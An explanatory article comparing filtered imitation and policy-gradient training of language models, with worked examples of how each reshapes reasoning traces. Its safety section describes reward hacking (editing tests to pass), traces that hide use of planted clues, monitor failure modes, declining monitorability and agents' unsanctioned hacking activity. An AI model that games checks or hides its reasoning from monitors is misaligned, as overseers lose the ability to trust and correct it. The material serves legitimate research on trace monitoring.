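# Filtered imitation and policy gradient: how strongly each shapes a language model's written reasoning

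## What are filtered imitation and policy gradient?

Filtered imitation and policy gradient are two ways of training a language model on reasoning it wrote itself. In both, the model attempts a set of problems, writing out its reasoning before each answer, and a checker grades the results. Filtered imitation keeps the attempts that passed and trains the model to reproduce them. Policy gradient gives every attempt a numerical reward and adjusts the model to make attempts with high rewards more likely and those with low rewards less likely.

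Ronald Williams published REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient algorithm, in 1992. Filtered imitation for language models dates mostly from 2022 and 2023. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2025, changed the field's approach. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* that earlier work on mathematical reasoning had mostly fine-tuned models on synthetic solutions, while o1 and R1 relied mainly on reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) with automatic checking.

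### How a model writes, and how training changes it

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the question and everything written so far. Software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product of the probabilities of its tokens. For three tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ written in response to a question x:

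p(y₁, y₂, y₃ | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂)

A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Raising it makes the token probabilities more equal, so the text varies more, while lowering it shifts probability towards the likeliest tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same question always yields the same text.

The reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is whatever the model writes before its final answer. In *Lecture 5* of a course on training language models, Nathan Lambert gives the example of adding the primes below 20. An ordinary model lists the eight primes and states that they sum to 77. A reasoning model, which is trained to work at length before answering, first goes through the numbers one by one, rejects 4 because it is 2×2, keeps a running total, and only then writes 77 in a box. On hard problems the trace can run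 to thousands of tokens. The same parameters (the model's billions of adjustable numbers) produce both the trace and the answer.

Fine-tuning means further training on a chosen set of texts. For each text, the training software computes the probability that the model gives to each successive token and adjusts the parameters to increase the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities. Afterwards the model is more likely to write those texts and others like them. The procedure does not distinguish sound steps from errors, so the model learns to copy both.

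A verifier supplies the missing judgement. For the primes question, it extracts the boxed number, compares it with 77 and returns a reward of 1 if they match. For a programming task, it runs tests, such as checking that a Fibonacci function returns 55 when given 10. This reward is outcome-only, meaning it depends only on the final answer or the finished program, so a trace can be muddled, mistaken or irrelevant and still earn the full reward.

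### One round on one problem

The simplest version of filtered imitation is rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT). In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) tested it on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Suppose the model makes six attempts at an invented problem of that kind: "A shelf holds 3 boxes of 4 pens each and 7 loose pens. How many pens are there?"

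| Attempt | Equations in the trace | Answer | What RFT does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 4 = 12, 12 + 7 = 19 | 19 | keeps it |
| B | 4 + 4 + 4 = 12, 12 + 7 = 19 | 19 | keeps it |
| C | the same as A, in other words | 19 | drops it as a duplicate |
| D | 3 × 4 = 11, 11 + 7 = 19 | 19 | drops it for false arithmetic |
| E | 3 + 4 = 7, 7 + 7 = 14 | 14 | drops it for a wrong answer |
| F | 3 × 4 = 12 | 12 | drops it for a wrong answer |

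The researchers add attempts A and B to the human-written solutions in the training set. They then return to the original pre-trained model and fine-tune it on the enlarged set, which completes the round. E and F have no effect on the model. Attempt D reaches the right answer because two errors cancel. Yuan and colleagues caught such cases by recomputing each equation in Python, so their filter checked a little of the reasoning as well as the final answer. A filter that compared only final answers would have kept D, and the model would have been trained on false arithmetic.

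In the real experiment, the model made 100 attempts per question at a temperature of 0.7. With LLaMA-7B, a small open model from Meta, an average of 53.3 attempts per question were correct, but only 5.25 of those used different equations. Accuracy on test questions rose from 35.9% with human solutions alone to 41.7%. The variety of the surviving traces helped much more than their number. The 33-billion-parameter LLaMA got 88.7 of its 100 attempts per training question correct, but its test accuracy did not improve (54.6% before, 54.5% after). Yuan and colleagues concluded that the larger model had overfitted the training questions and so produced only 2.78 distinct solutions to each.

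### Expert iteration and its descendants

The idea of improving a model by imitating a better version of its own output came to language models from board games. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, called it expert iteration and tried it on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Their expert was a search program that simulated 10,000 continuations before each move, so it played well but slowly. A neural network, the apprentice, learned to quickly predict the expert's moves. The researchers then strengthened the expert by using the apprentice to steer the search towards promising moves, and trained a new apprentice on the result. Search guided by an apprentice won 97% of its games against unguided search. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) explains that AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that reached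 superhuman play in chess, Go and shogi, has a similar loop.

Most versions for language models replace the tree search with sampling and a filter. The attempts that pass the filter are better on average than what the model usually writes, so the model improves by imitating them.

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), short for Self-Taught Reasoner, is an early and influential example of filtered imitation. The researchers began with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and about ten worked examples to show it the format. The model attempted each question once, with greedy decoding. If its answer was wrong, it tried again with the correct answer in the prompt as a hint. If the second attempt succeeded, its trace went into the training set with the hint removed, so these traces may not honestly show how the model reached the answer. The researchers fine-tuned the model on all the traces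 that led to correct answers, used the fine-tuned model to make new attempts, and repeated the cycle until accuracy levelled off. Each round of fine-tuning started from the original pre-trained model to limit overfitting. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, STaR reached 72.5%, compared with 68.8% without hints and 60.0% for the same model trained to answer directly.

Zelikman and colleagues also tried replacing the hints with more attempts sampled at a higher temperature. The model then reached more right answers by wrong reasoning, and on addition problems its working degenerated into nonsense. Nearly all later methods still sample this way. In preliminary tests for *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) found the opposite, with hints producing many more traces that had a correct answer but faulty reasoning. The results may differ because of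 the strength of the models. Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, which could solve only 3.1% of GSM8K from worked examples, whereas Singh and colleagues used Google's far larger PaLM 2.

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) developed RAFT for a different purpose, to make chat models more helpful and less harmful. No verifier exists for that, so they used a reward model (a second network trained on human preferences) to score K responses to each prompt. They then fine-tuned the current model on the best of the K, so changes accumulated from one batch to the next. Xiong and colleagues later applied RAFT to mathematics with a right-or-wrong verifier.

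ReST (Reinforced Self-Training) samples a large set of outputs once, then fine-tunes on them in several steps, raising the reward threshold each time. It also mixes in human-written text. Singh and colleagues simplified it into ReST-EM. They dropped the human-written text and the rising threshold, which has no effect when rewards are only 0 or 1, and restarted from the base model in every round. Restarting hardly reduced performance on the target tasks and left the model much better at tasks it had not trained on. The gains from ReST-EM shrank after a couple of rounds, which Singh and colleagues read as a sign of overfitting to a small set of problems.

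| Method | Attempts per problem | What survives | Which model the next fine-tuning starts from | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert iteration (Hex) | a tree search for each position | the search's preferred moves | a fresh network | many |
| STaR | one, plus one with a hint | correct answers | the original | until accuracy levels off |
| RFT | 100 | correct, validly computed, distinct | the original | one |
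| RAFT | K | the highest-scoring response | the current model | many, on small batches |
| ReST | many | responses above a rising threshold | the previous round's model | several |
| ReST-EM | many | correct answers | the original | a few |

### REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. A language model is a policy whose actions are tokens. The policy gradient is the direction in which to shift the parameters so that average reward rises fastest, and training estimates that direction from sampled attempts. REINFORCE does so in the most direct way. For an attempt y at question x with reward r, the change in the parameters θ is

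Δθ = η · (r − b) · ∇ log p(y | x)

where η is a small step size, ∇ log p(y | x) is the direction that makes this attempt more probable, and b is a baseline, usually the average reward. In the pens example, with a verifier that looks only at answers, four attempts out of six earn 1 and the average is 0.67. Attempts A to D then carry a weight of +0.33, and training makes them more probable. E and F carry −0.67, and training makes them less probable. These failures are the negative samples that filtered imitation throws away. STaR is nonetheless a close relative: Zelikman and colleagues themselves described it as an approximation to a policy gradient.

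Strict REINFORCE is on-policy, which means that after every step the model has to produce new attempts before it can take another. Writing thousands of long traces is slow, so developers prefer to take several steps on each batch. The danger is that the estimate holds only near the model that wrote the attempts. Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, deals with this by limiting how much credit any one batch can give. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, had each update maximise

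min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

Here ρ is the probability of an action under the updated model divided by its probability when the model took it. A, the advantage, measures how much better the action turned out than expected, and ε is typically 0.2. Suppose a token had a probability of 10%. If it belonged to a good attempt, the formula's value increases as that probability rises to 12%, then stays flat. If it belonged to a bad attempt, the value increases as the probability falls to 8%, then stays flat. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that random behaviour gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the method averaged 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit.

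PPO gets its expectations from a critic, a second network that learns to predict the eventual reward from a partly finished attempt. For language models that is expensive. The critic is usually about as large as the model itself, and it has to estimate the worth of every token although the reward arrives only at the end. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, removed the critic. Their method, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, draws a group of G attempts at the same question and compares each attempt with the rest of the group:

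Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Every token in attempt i receives the same advantage Aᵢ, and PPO's clipping applies as before. In the pens example, the four attempts that end in 19 get +0.71 and the two failures get −1.41. Attempt D reaches 19 only because its errors cancel, but it gets the same advantage as attempt A. If all six attempts had succeeded, or all six had failed, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question.

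Shao and colleagues drew 64 attempts per question and scored them with a trained reward model. Much work on reasoning has since replaced the reward model with a verifier that marks each attempt right or wrong, and *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the formula in that form. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), notes that without a critic, GRPO often needs far more attempts per prompt, because it values each attempt only relative to the others for that prompt.

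Practice has changed since these papers introduced the methods. Developers now often widen the upper clipping limit so that rare tokens can gain probability faster, or clip in a different place. Lambert reports that they also skip questions on which every attempt gets the same result.

### Terms for what training does to a model

Entropy measures how spread out a model's choices are. If a model starts the pens problem by multiplying half the time and adding the other half, that choice has an entropy of 1 bit. If it multiplies 99 times in 100, the entropy is 0.08 bits.

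KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and the result depends on the order in which they are compared. Suppose the model multiplied 99% of the time before training and 50% afterwards. The divergence of the new model from the old is about 2.3 bits, while that of the old from the new is about 0.9. The first divergence is large whenever the new model often does something the old one almost never did. Dong and colleagues therefore used it as a penalty to keep a model near its starting point. GRPO originally included such a penalty too. Training on single-turn mathematics now usually omits it, but Lambert says it is coming back for long tasks in which a model acts as an agent.

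Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. With four correct attempts out of six, pass@1 is 67% and pass@2 is 93%, since only one of the fifteen possible pairs consists of two failures. Training can raise pass@1 without raising pass@k for large k if it makes the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

Reward hacking is earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. For example, a coding model might edit the tests until they pass instead of fixing the bug.

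The remaining terms describe the trace, and people often confuse them. Legibility is how easily a reader can follow the trace. Some early reasoning models switched between English and Chinese halfway through a calculation, which made their traces less legible. Faithfulness is how well the trace reflects what produced the answer. Researchers often test it by planting a clue, such as a leaked answer, in the question. Models often use the clue without mentioning it in the trace, as *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) recounts. Such a trace is unfaithful even if it is easy to follow.

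Monitorability is how well a monitor, usually another language model, can predict or detect a behaviour of interest by reading the trace. In the tests in *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), the monitor sees the trace and some context but not the final answer. It may have to judge whether a planted clue swayed the model, name the theorems the model applied, or predict a property of the answer. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways monitoring can fail: the information is missing from the trace, it is there but hard to understand, or it is clear but the monitor still gets it wrong.

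Faithfulness and monitorability also don't always occur together. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) added hints from a supposed authority to factual questions. A monitor could tell which answers had changed, but seven analyses of the models' internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. They found the reverse in a study of security flaws, where the models' internal activity carried relevant information that influenced their output, but a monitor did no better than always guessing the more common verdict.

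### Why anyone reads traces for safety

A model's internal computation consists of numbers that nobody can yet read reliably, but its trace is in ordinary language. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper with contributors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, gives two reasons to expect the trace to be informative. First, a model may have to think out loud on hard tasks. In a transformer, the standard design, information passes upwards through a fixed number of layers for each token, and it can get from a late layer back to an early one only through a token already written. A long enough sequence of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the trace. Second, models tend to think out loud on easier tasks too, out of habit. Models that exploited flaws in their training tasks have written "Let's hack" in their traces, where a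 monitor could catch it.

The argument has limits, which Korbak and colleagues acknowledge. Harmful acts that need little reasoning may leave no sign in the trace, and the information a trace has to carry may not be in a form that people understand. But the argument explains why training pressure matters. Outcome-only training never scores the trace and changes it only through whatever helps the model reach a rewarded answer. It therefore creates no direct pressure to hide an intention in the trace or to keep the trace readable. If training scores the trace itself, the model may instead learn to write reasoning that looks good but does not match its decisions.

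By late 2026, developers were reporting this problem in their own models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) collects their disclosures. OpenAI reported a substantial drop in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra compared with its earlier models, and Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors, though still legible. OpenAI has also said that its trace monitor would probably have caught its agents' unsanctioned activity in the Hugging Face hacking incident if the monitor had been running.

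None of this shows that policy gradient is the cause. GPT-6 Astra can do many more tasks without a trace, and Davies and Bearman cite press reports of a "looped" design that lets the model do more reasoning internally, though OpenAI has not categorically confirmed them. Such a change could weaken monitoring however a developer trained the model. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues listed as an open question how much pressure of each kind a trace can take before it stops being informative.

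## How does a single update change the probability of a reasoning trace?

Filtered imitation and policy gradient differ in how much a single update changes the probability of a trace, and in whether training on a failed trace can make that trace less likely. When the reward depends only on whether the answer is right or wrong, one number per prompt accounts for most of the difference. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) derives this number for the main algorithms.

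### One direction, three multipliers

Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model responds to prompt x with the text y, which includes both the reasoning trace and the answer. The success rate p on that prompt is the sum of π(y | x) over every text the verifier would accept. In the pens problem, these are all the texts that end in 19, whatever reasoning comes before it.

REINFORCE with a reward of 1 or 0 and no baseline follows the gradient of p, the direction in which the success rate rises fastest. The proof needs one rule of calculus, ∇ log π = ∇π / π, which means that ∇π = π ∇ log π. Then

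∇p = Σ ∇π(y | x) = Σ π(y | x) ∇ log π(y | x)

with both sums running over correct texts only. The right-hand side is an average over everything the model writes, in which correct attempts count fully and failed ones count zero. A trainer can estimate it by sampling some attempts, adding up ∇ log π for the correct ones and dividing by the total number of attempts.

Filtered imitation adds up the same terms. If the trainer averages over the kept samples for each prompt, the sum is divided by the number of correct attempts instead, which makes the result larger by a factor of 1/p:

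∇p / p = ∇ log p

For a single prompt, fine-tuning on fresh correct samples moves the model in the same direction as policy gradient, but further. GRPO also moves it in that direction, but divides the update by the standard deviation of the rewards. For a right-or-wrong reward, this is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the model's probability of answering correctly. Davis and Recht show that with many attempts per prompt, GRPO performs gradient ascent on 2 arcsin √p.

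| Success rate p | REINFORCE: 1 | Filtered imitation, averaged per prompt: 1/p | GRPO: 1/√(p(1 − p)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 10.05 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 4 | 2.31 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.11 | 3.33 |

The learning rate can absorb any factor that all prompts share, so the multipliers should be compared only within a column. REINFORCE gives every prompt the same multiplier. Under filtered imitation, the multiplier for a prompt the model solves 25% of the time is 3.6 times the multiplier for one it solves 90% of the time. Under GRPO, the easier prompt's multiplier is 1.44 times the harder one's, because the multiplier rises as the solve rate approaches either 0% or 100%.

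The push depends on both the multiplier and ∇p, which shrinks when success is very rare or nearly certain. In a toy model whose only parameter is the log-odds of success, ∇p equals p(1 − p). At a success rate of 1%, the push is 0.01 under REINFORCE, 0.1 under GRPO and 0.99 under filtered imitation. At 90%, the figures are 0.09, 0.3 and 0.1, respectively.

A multiplier of 100 also presupposes that the model produces a correct attempt to learn from. Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, calculated what happens with a fixed number of attempts N, when the trainer averages over the successes and skips the prompt if there are none. The expected multiplier is then

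(1 − (1 − p)^N) / p

With eight attempts per prompt, filtered imitation multiplies the baseline-free REINFORCE gradient by 3.6 on average when the success rate p is 25%, close to the ideal 1/p of 4. At a success rate of 1%, the factor is only 7.7, while the ideal is 100. With a single attempt the factor is exactly 1, so the two algorithms are the same. With N attempts, the update follows the gradient of pass@1 + ½ pass@2 + … + (1/N) pass@N. *SERA* (2026) addresses the shortfall on hard prompts by giving them more of the sampling budget. Davis and Recht point out that sampling until a set number of attempts are correct gives the full 1/p, though this may take many attempts on a hard prompt.

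Davis and Recht doubt that the choice of multiplier matters much. A sufficiently flexible model has the same optimum under all three, which is to solve every prompt every time, and they see no reason to prefer any rescaling to plain p. Tajwar and colleagues found that the choice mattered a lot when they trained an image classifier on ImageNet with a reward of 1 for the right class and 0 otherwise. Success was rare at first, and REINFORCE made no meaningful progress even with very many samples per image. Averaging over successes came close to ordinary supervised training, which can compute ∇ log p exactly.

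These positions are compatible, because Davis and Recht allow that rescaling may affect how training approaches the optimum, and a model that almost never succeeds may make little progress toward it. The effect of rescaling may be small for language models that already succeed fairly often. *ANCORA* (2026) compared two weights for a group with m successes: 1/m, which corresponds to filtered imitation, and 1/√m, which corresponds to GRPO. It reports no large or consistent difference in early runs, although these were not a controlled comparison.

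### Pooling the kept samples

The 1/p multiplier depends on averaging the loss within each prompt, which common forms of filtered imitation do not do. In RAFT as Xiong and colleagues describe it, the kept samples from all prompts go into one dataset, and the loss is summed over it. Each prompt's influence is then proportional to its number of kept samples, which is proportional to p, and this cancels the 1/p.

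Suppose the model makes 100 attempts at each of two prompts and succeeds on 25% of them for one prompt and 90% for the other. The filter keeps about 25 attempts from the harder prompt and 90 from the easier one, so the easier prompt supplies about 78% of the training data. The first update on this pooled set has the same expected direction as REINFORCE without a baseline. Averaging per prompt would weight the two prompts equally.

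Yao, Hao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* that filtered imitation should average within each prompt instead of pooling across prompts, because they treat the trace as a hidden variable. Their algorithm samples from the traces the model would write given that its answer is correct, then fits the model to those samples. They say that drawing equally many attempts from each prompt over-represents easy prompts in the kept set, so they choose the number of attempts for each prompt by its success rate and the size of its gradients.

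Whether hard or easy prompts have more influence also depends on other details of the filter. STaR takes one greedy attempt per question, so without hints a question contributes either one trace or none, however close the model was to solving it. RFT removes duplicates, which limits how much an easy prompt can contribute if its correct attempts are mostly copies of a few solutions.

### Eight attempts, two of them correct

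Suppose the model makes eight attempts at one prompt and two are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. GRPO gives each correct attempt a weight of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73 and each failure a weight of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Filtered imitation gives each correct attempt a weight of 1 and each failure a weight of 0. The table below compares several rules on the same scale, where the update is the average of weight times ∇ log π over all eight attempts.

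| Rule | Each correct attempt | Each failed attempt | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Filtered imitation, pooled | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| REINFORCE, average reward as baseline | 0.75 | −0.25 | 1 |
| GRPO | 1.73 | −0.58 | 2.31 |
| Filtered imitation, averaged per prompt | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Averaging over successes, with a baseline | 3 | −1 | 4 |

The gaps between the weights for success and failure are 1, 2.31 and 4, the same as the multipliers in the earlier table for a success rate of 25%. Only this gap affects the expected update, so weights of 4 and 0 produce the same update on average as weights of 3 and −1.

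Under GRPO, the balance between rewarding successes and penalizing failures changes with the prompt's difficulty. If one attempt in eight succeeds, it gets a weight of +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If seven succeed, each success gets +0.38 and the failure gets −2.65. A rare failure on an easy prompt is therefore weighted far more heavily than any other attempt in its group, whereas filtered imitation would ignore it.

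### What failed attempts contribute

A baseline is harmless on average because probabilities sum to one. Averaged over everything the model might write, ∇ log π comes to

Σ π(y | x) ∇ log π(y | x) = Σ ∇π(y | x) = ∇1 = 0

Subtracting the same number from every reward therefore does not change the expected update, provided the samples come from the current model. If the baseline is the group's average reward, which includes each attempt's own reward, the expected REINFORCE update keeps its direction but shrinks by one-eighth in a group of eight. Intuitively, making correct traces more probable makes other traces less probable, so filtered imitation also lowers the probability of failed traces without training on them.

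In on-policy training, using failures as well as successes makes the gradient estimate more precise, which helps when there are only a few attempts per prompt. In the one-parameter model with a success rate of 25%, ∇ log π is 0.75 for a correct attempt and −0.25 for a failure. Without a baseline, a success contributes 0.75 and a failure contributes nothing, for an average of 0.1875 per attempt. With a baseline of 0.25, a success contributes 0.5625 and a failure 0.0625, and the average is still 0.1875. But the standard deviation falls from 0.32 to 0.22 because every attempt now provides some information.

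A poor choice of baseline can make an update lower the probability of every attempt at a prompt. Xiong and colleagues' plain version of REINFORCE did this whenever all the attempts failed, because it used rewards of +1 and −1 and subtracted no baseline. Removing such prompts increased training reward more than any other change they tried. GRPO already gives these prompts zero weight. Dividing by the standard deviation added little once the researchers had removed prompts whose attempts all received the same reward.

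If successes earn a reward of +1 and failures −1, subtracting a baseline of −1 gives successes a weight of 2 and failures a weight of 0, which is filtered imitation. Discarding failures is therefore one choice of baseline, and on fresh samples that choice affects only the noise in the update. Failures have a larger effect once a trainer normalises the weights, clips the update or keeps training on outdated samples.

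### Successes from an older model

Filtered imitation usually samples once per round and then takes many steps on the kept set. After the first step, the samples come from an earlier version of the model than the one being updated. Zelikman and colleagues listed this among the approximations that separate STaR from a true policy gradient. Qin and Springenberg (2025) explain in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* that filtered imitation still works because it maximises a lower bound on the expected reward. Their result builds on older work in reinforcement learning.

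Let μ be the sampler, the model that wrote the attempts, and π the model in training. The expected reward J of π is an average over samples from μ, if each sample counts in proportion to how much more probable it has become:

J = average over μ of (π/μ) · R

Here R is the reward, 1 or 0. For any positive number u, u ≥ 1 + log u. Putting π/μ in place of u gives

J ≥ average over μ of (1 + log π − log μ) · R

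The terms without π are constants because the sampler is fixed. The remaining term is the sampler's success rate times the average of log π over the correct samples. Fine-tuning on the kept samples increases this term, which raises a lower bound on the expected reward.

The lower bound equals the true value only when u = 1, meaning that the model gives each correct sample the same probability as the sampler did. If a trace has become twice as probable, its true factor is 2, but the bound uses 1.69. For a trace that has become ten times as probable, the bound uses 3.3 instead of 10, and for one that has become a tenth as probable, it uses −1.3 instead of 0.1. As training moves the model away from the sampler, the bound falls further below the reward, and maximising the bound becomes a worse way of maximising the reward.

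Qin and Springenberg illustrate the drawback with a choice between two levers. The left lever pays 1 half the time, and the right lever pays 1 every time. The sampler picks each equally often and earns 0.75 on average. Two-thirds of its successes are right pulls, so a model fitted to them pulls right two-thirds of the time and earns 0.83. More training on the same samples would not improve it, although pulling right every time would earn 1. Maximizing the bound cannot produce that policy, because a third of the kept samples are left pulls and the logarithm of their probability falls without limit as that probability approaches zero. Training on fresh successes from the improved model would make it pull right more often.

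Their own remedy suggests that the shortfall comes from the age of the samples, though they attribute it to the missing failures. They weight each kept sample by how much more probable it has become under a recent copy of the model, which makes up for the sample's age. With these weights the model learns to pull right every time, even though it still trains only on successes.

Such a weight is a ratio of two probabilities, which can become enormous over a long trace, so Qin and Springenberg clip and smooth it. After training on 1,000 curated traces written by a Gemini model, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 66.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, with their method and 56.7% with ordinary fine-tuning. The test has 30 problems, so the difference is three problems.

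Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) found in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* that another reweighting method, which multiplies the loss by the model's own probability for the text, also tightens the bound but lets the model drift. On 10,000 medical questions, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model's score fell slightly, from 31.4% before training to 29.2% after. Adding a KL penalty that held the model near its starting point raised the score to 42.0%. The training texts in both experiments came from outside the model, so the experiments test the reweighting and not filtered imitation of a model's own traces.

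### Failures from an older model

When a model trains only on old successes, the objective has a maximum, which the model reaches by matching the distribution of correct traces in the dataset. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) considers what happens when old failures are included and a trainer keeps applying the REINFORCE update to the same fixed set of attempts, with a reward of +1 for successes and −1 for failures. The objective is then the sum of the log-probabilities of the successes minus the sum for the failures. Every tenfold cut in the probability of a failed trace raises it by 2.3, whether the cut is from 10% to 1% or from 0.001% to 0.0001%. The objective therefore has no upper limit, and training can push the parameters to extreme values.

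On-policy training avoids this because a trace that has become rare seldom appears among new samples, so updates seldom push its probability down further. In a fixed dataset, the trace appears as often as before. Le Roux and colleagues saw the effect in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on GSM8K, with 16 sampled solutions per question and no KL penalty. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. By the end, most of the model's outputs were degenerate and lacked even the phrase that should introduce the answer.

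PPO's clipping prevents the collapse by removing a sample from the update once its probability has moved far enough in the intended direction. In the same experiment, most samples soon reached that limit and PPO made little progress. Clipping works much better when the trainer draws new samples after a few updates, as GRPO normally does.

Le Roux and colleagues instead give successes full weight, as in filtered imitation, and weight each failure by π/μ, capped at 1. A failed trace that is now a tenth as probable as when it was sampled gets a tenth of the weight. As in on-policy sampling, failures then have less effect as they become less probable, and the objective again has an upper limit. Training on successes alone was also stable but ended with substantially lower accuracy.

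On old data, the baseline also changes the expected update. A negative baseline adds a push towards everything the sampler wrote, right or wrong, which keeps the model near the sampler, while a positive baseline pushes it away. Le Roux and colleagues varied the baseline to change the relative weight of successes and failures. Accuracy peaked when successes made up about 10–20% of the total weight and fell markedly above 50%, whereas filtered imitation gives successes 100% of the weight. This result applies to the tapered update on reused samples, not to training that resamples after every step.

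### Credit for individual tokens

The weights so far apply to whole attempts. A trace's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so weighting the trace gives every token the same weight. In the eight-attempt example, suppose a correct trace contains a pointless detour. GRPO gives each token of the detour a weight of +1.73, the same as the tokens of the decisive step, and filtered imitation gives them all a weight of 1. Now suppose a failed trace contains nine sound steps and one mistake. GRPO gives all ten steps a weight of −0.58, which pushes their probabilities down, while filtered imitation discards the whole trace, including the sound steps.

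Over many samples, some of this misplaced credit cancels. If a stock phrase appears equally often in correct and failed traces, the updates from correct traces without it offset the updates from correct traces with it, so neither method changes its frequency on average. A phrase that appears more often in correct traces becomes more common, whether or not it helped. With few samples, or many passes over the same ones, training also reinforces phrases that are associated with success only by chance.

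The same rule applies to traces with flawed reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proves that GRPO favours sound traces on average if they reach the right answer more often than flawed ones do. Suppose 40% of traces are sound and succeed 90% of the time, while flawed ones succeed 30% of the time. The average GRPO advantage is then +0.72 for a sound trace and −0.48 for a flawed one. A filter that checks only the answer also favours sound traces, raising their share from 40% to 67%.

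The whole argument depends on this assumption, though, because both methods would favour a shortcut that reached the right answer more often than sound reasoning did. *RL-STaR* (2024) shows that, in a toy model with two reasoning steps, filtered imitation makes flawed traces rarer over successive rounds, provided the starting model already does better than chance.

Even when every token in a trace gets equal credit, the trace's total weight depends on how the trainer averages the loss. If the trainer divides each attempt's loss by its length, a 4,000-token trace has the same total weight as a 1,000-token trace, so each token in the longer trace has a quarter as much weight. If the trainer averages over all tokens in the group instead, the longer trace has four times the total weight, whether the update raises its probability after a success or lowers it after a failure. *AceReason-Nemotron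 1.1* (2025), a recipe for training models on mathematics and code, uses the second method on the grounds that learning to write long traces matters more.

PPO can weight tokens differently because its objective has a separate advantage for each step, as shown in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025). The critic's predictions are used to estimate these advantages. In the simplest version, a token's advantage is how much it changes the predicted chance of success. In the failed pens attempt that began by adding 3 and 4, if the critic predicts a 67% chance of success at the start and 10% after "3 + 4", that step gets −0.57. The advantages of the remaining tokens add up to −0.10 as the prediction falls to zero. The total is −0.67, the same weight that REINFORCE would give to every token of the attempt, but PPO assigns most of it to the mistake.

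The critic predicts only the final reward, so it gives a high value to a false or unreadable step that usually leads to a right answer.

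## How far can each method push traces over a whole training run?

With an exact verifier, one round of filtered imitation has a fixed target, which is the original model's output distribution with the failures removed. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) calls this distribution the filtered model and shows that policy gradient with a KL penalty has nearly the same target. In practice, both methods can miss it and end up far from each other, because models cannot reproduce the distribution exactly and training repeats its updates many times.

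### The filtered target

Let π₀ be the original model and p its success rate on a prompt x. The filtered target is

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) / p if y is correct, and 0 if it is not

Dividing by p makes the probabilities add up to one again without changing the ratio between the probabilities of any two correct texts. Suppose a model working on the pens problem reaches 19 by multiplying in 20% of its attempts and by adding in 5%, and fails in the other 75%. In the filtered target, 80% of the texts use multiplication and 20% use addition, the same four-to-one ratio as before.

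The target's KL divergence from the original model is easy to work out, since π*/π₀ equals 1/p for every text the target can produce:

KL(π* ‖ π₀) = Σ π* log(π*/π₀) = log(1/p) = −log p

With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. A success rate of 25% gives 2 bits, and a success rate of 1 in 64 gives 6 bits. Each extra bit doubles the average number of attempts the model needs for one success, from 4 at 2 bits to 64 at 6 bits. The 100 attempts per question in RFT are enough for a selection of about 6.6 bits.

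Dymetman proves that no other distribution that is always correct lies closer to the original model. For any such distribution q,

KL(q ‖ π₀) = KL(q ‖ π*) − log p

If a trained model always writes the same correct text, and the original model gave that text a probability of 1 in 1,024, the trained model is 10 bits from the original. If the original model was correct 25% of the time, only 2 of those bits were needed to make every answer correct. The other 8 come from no longer writing any other correct text.

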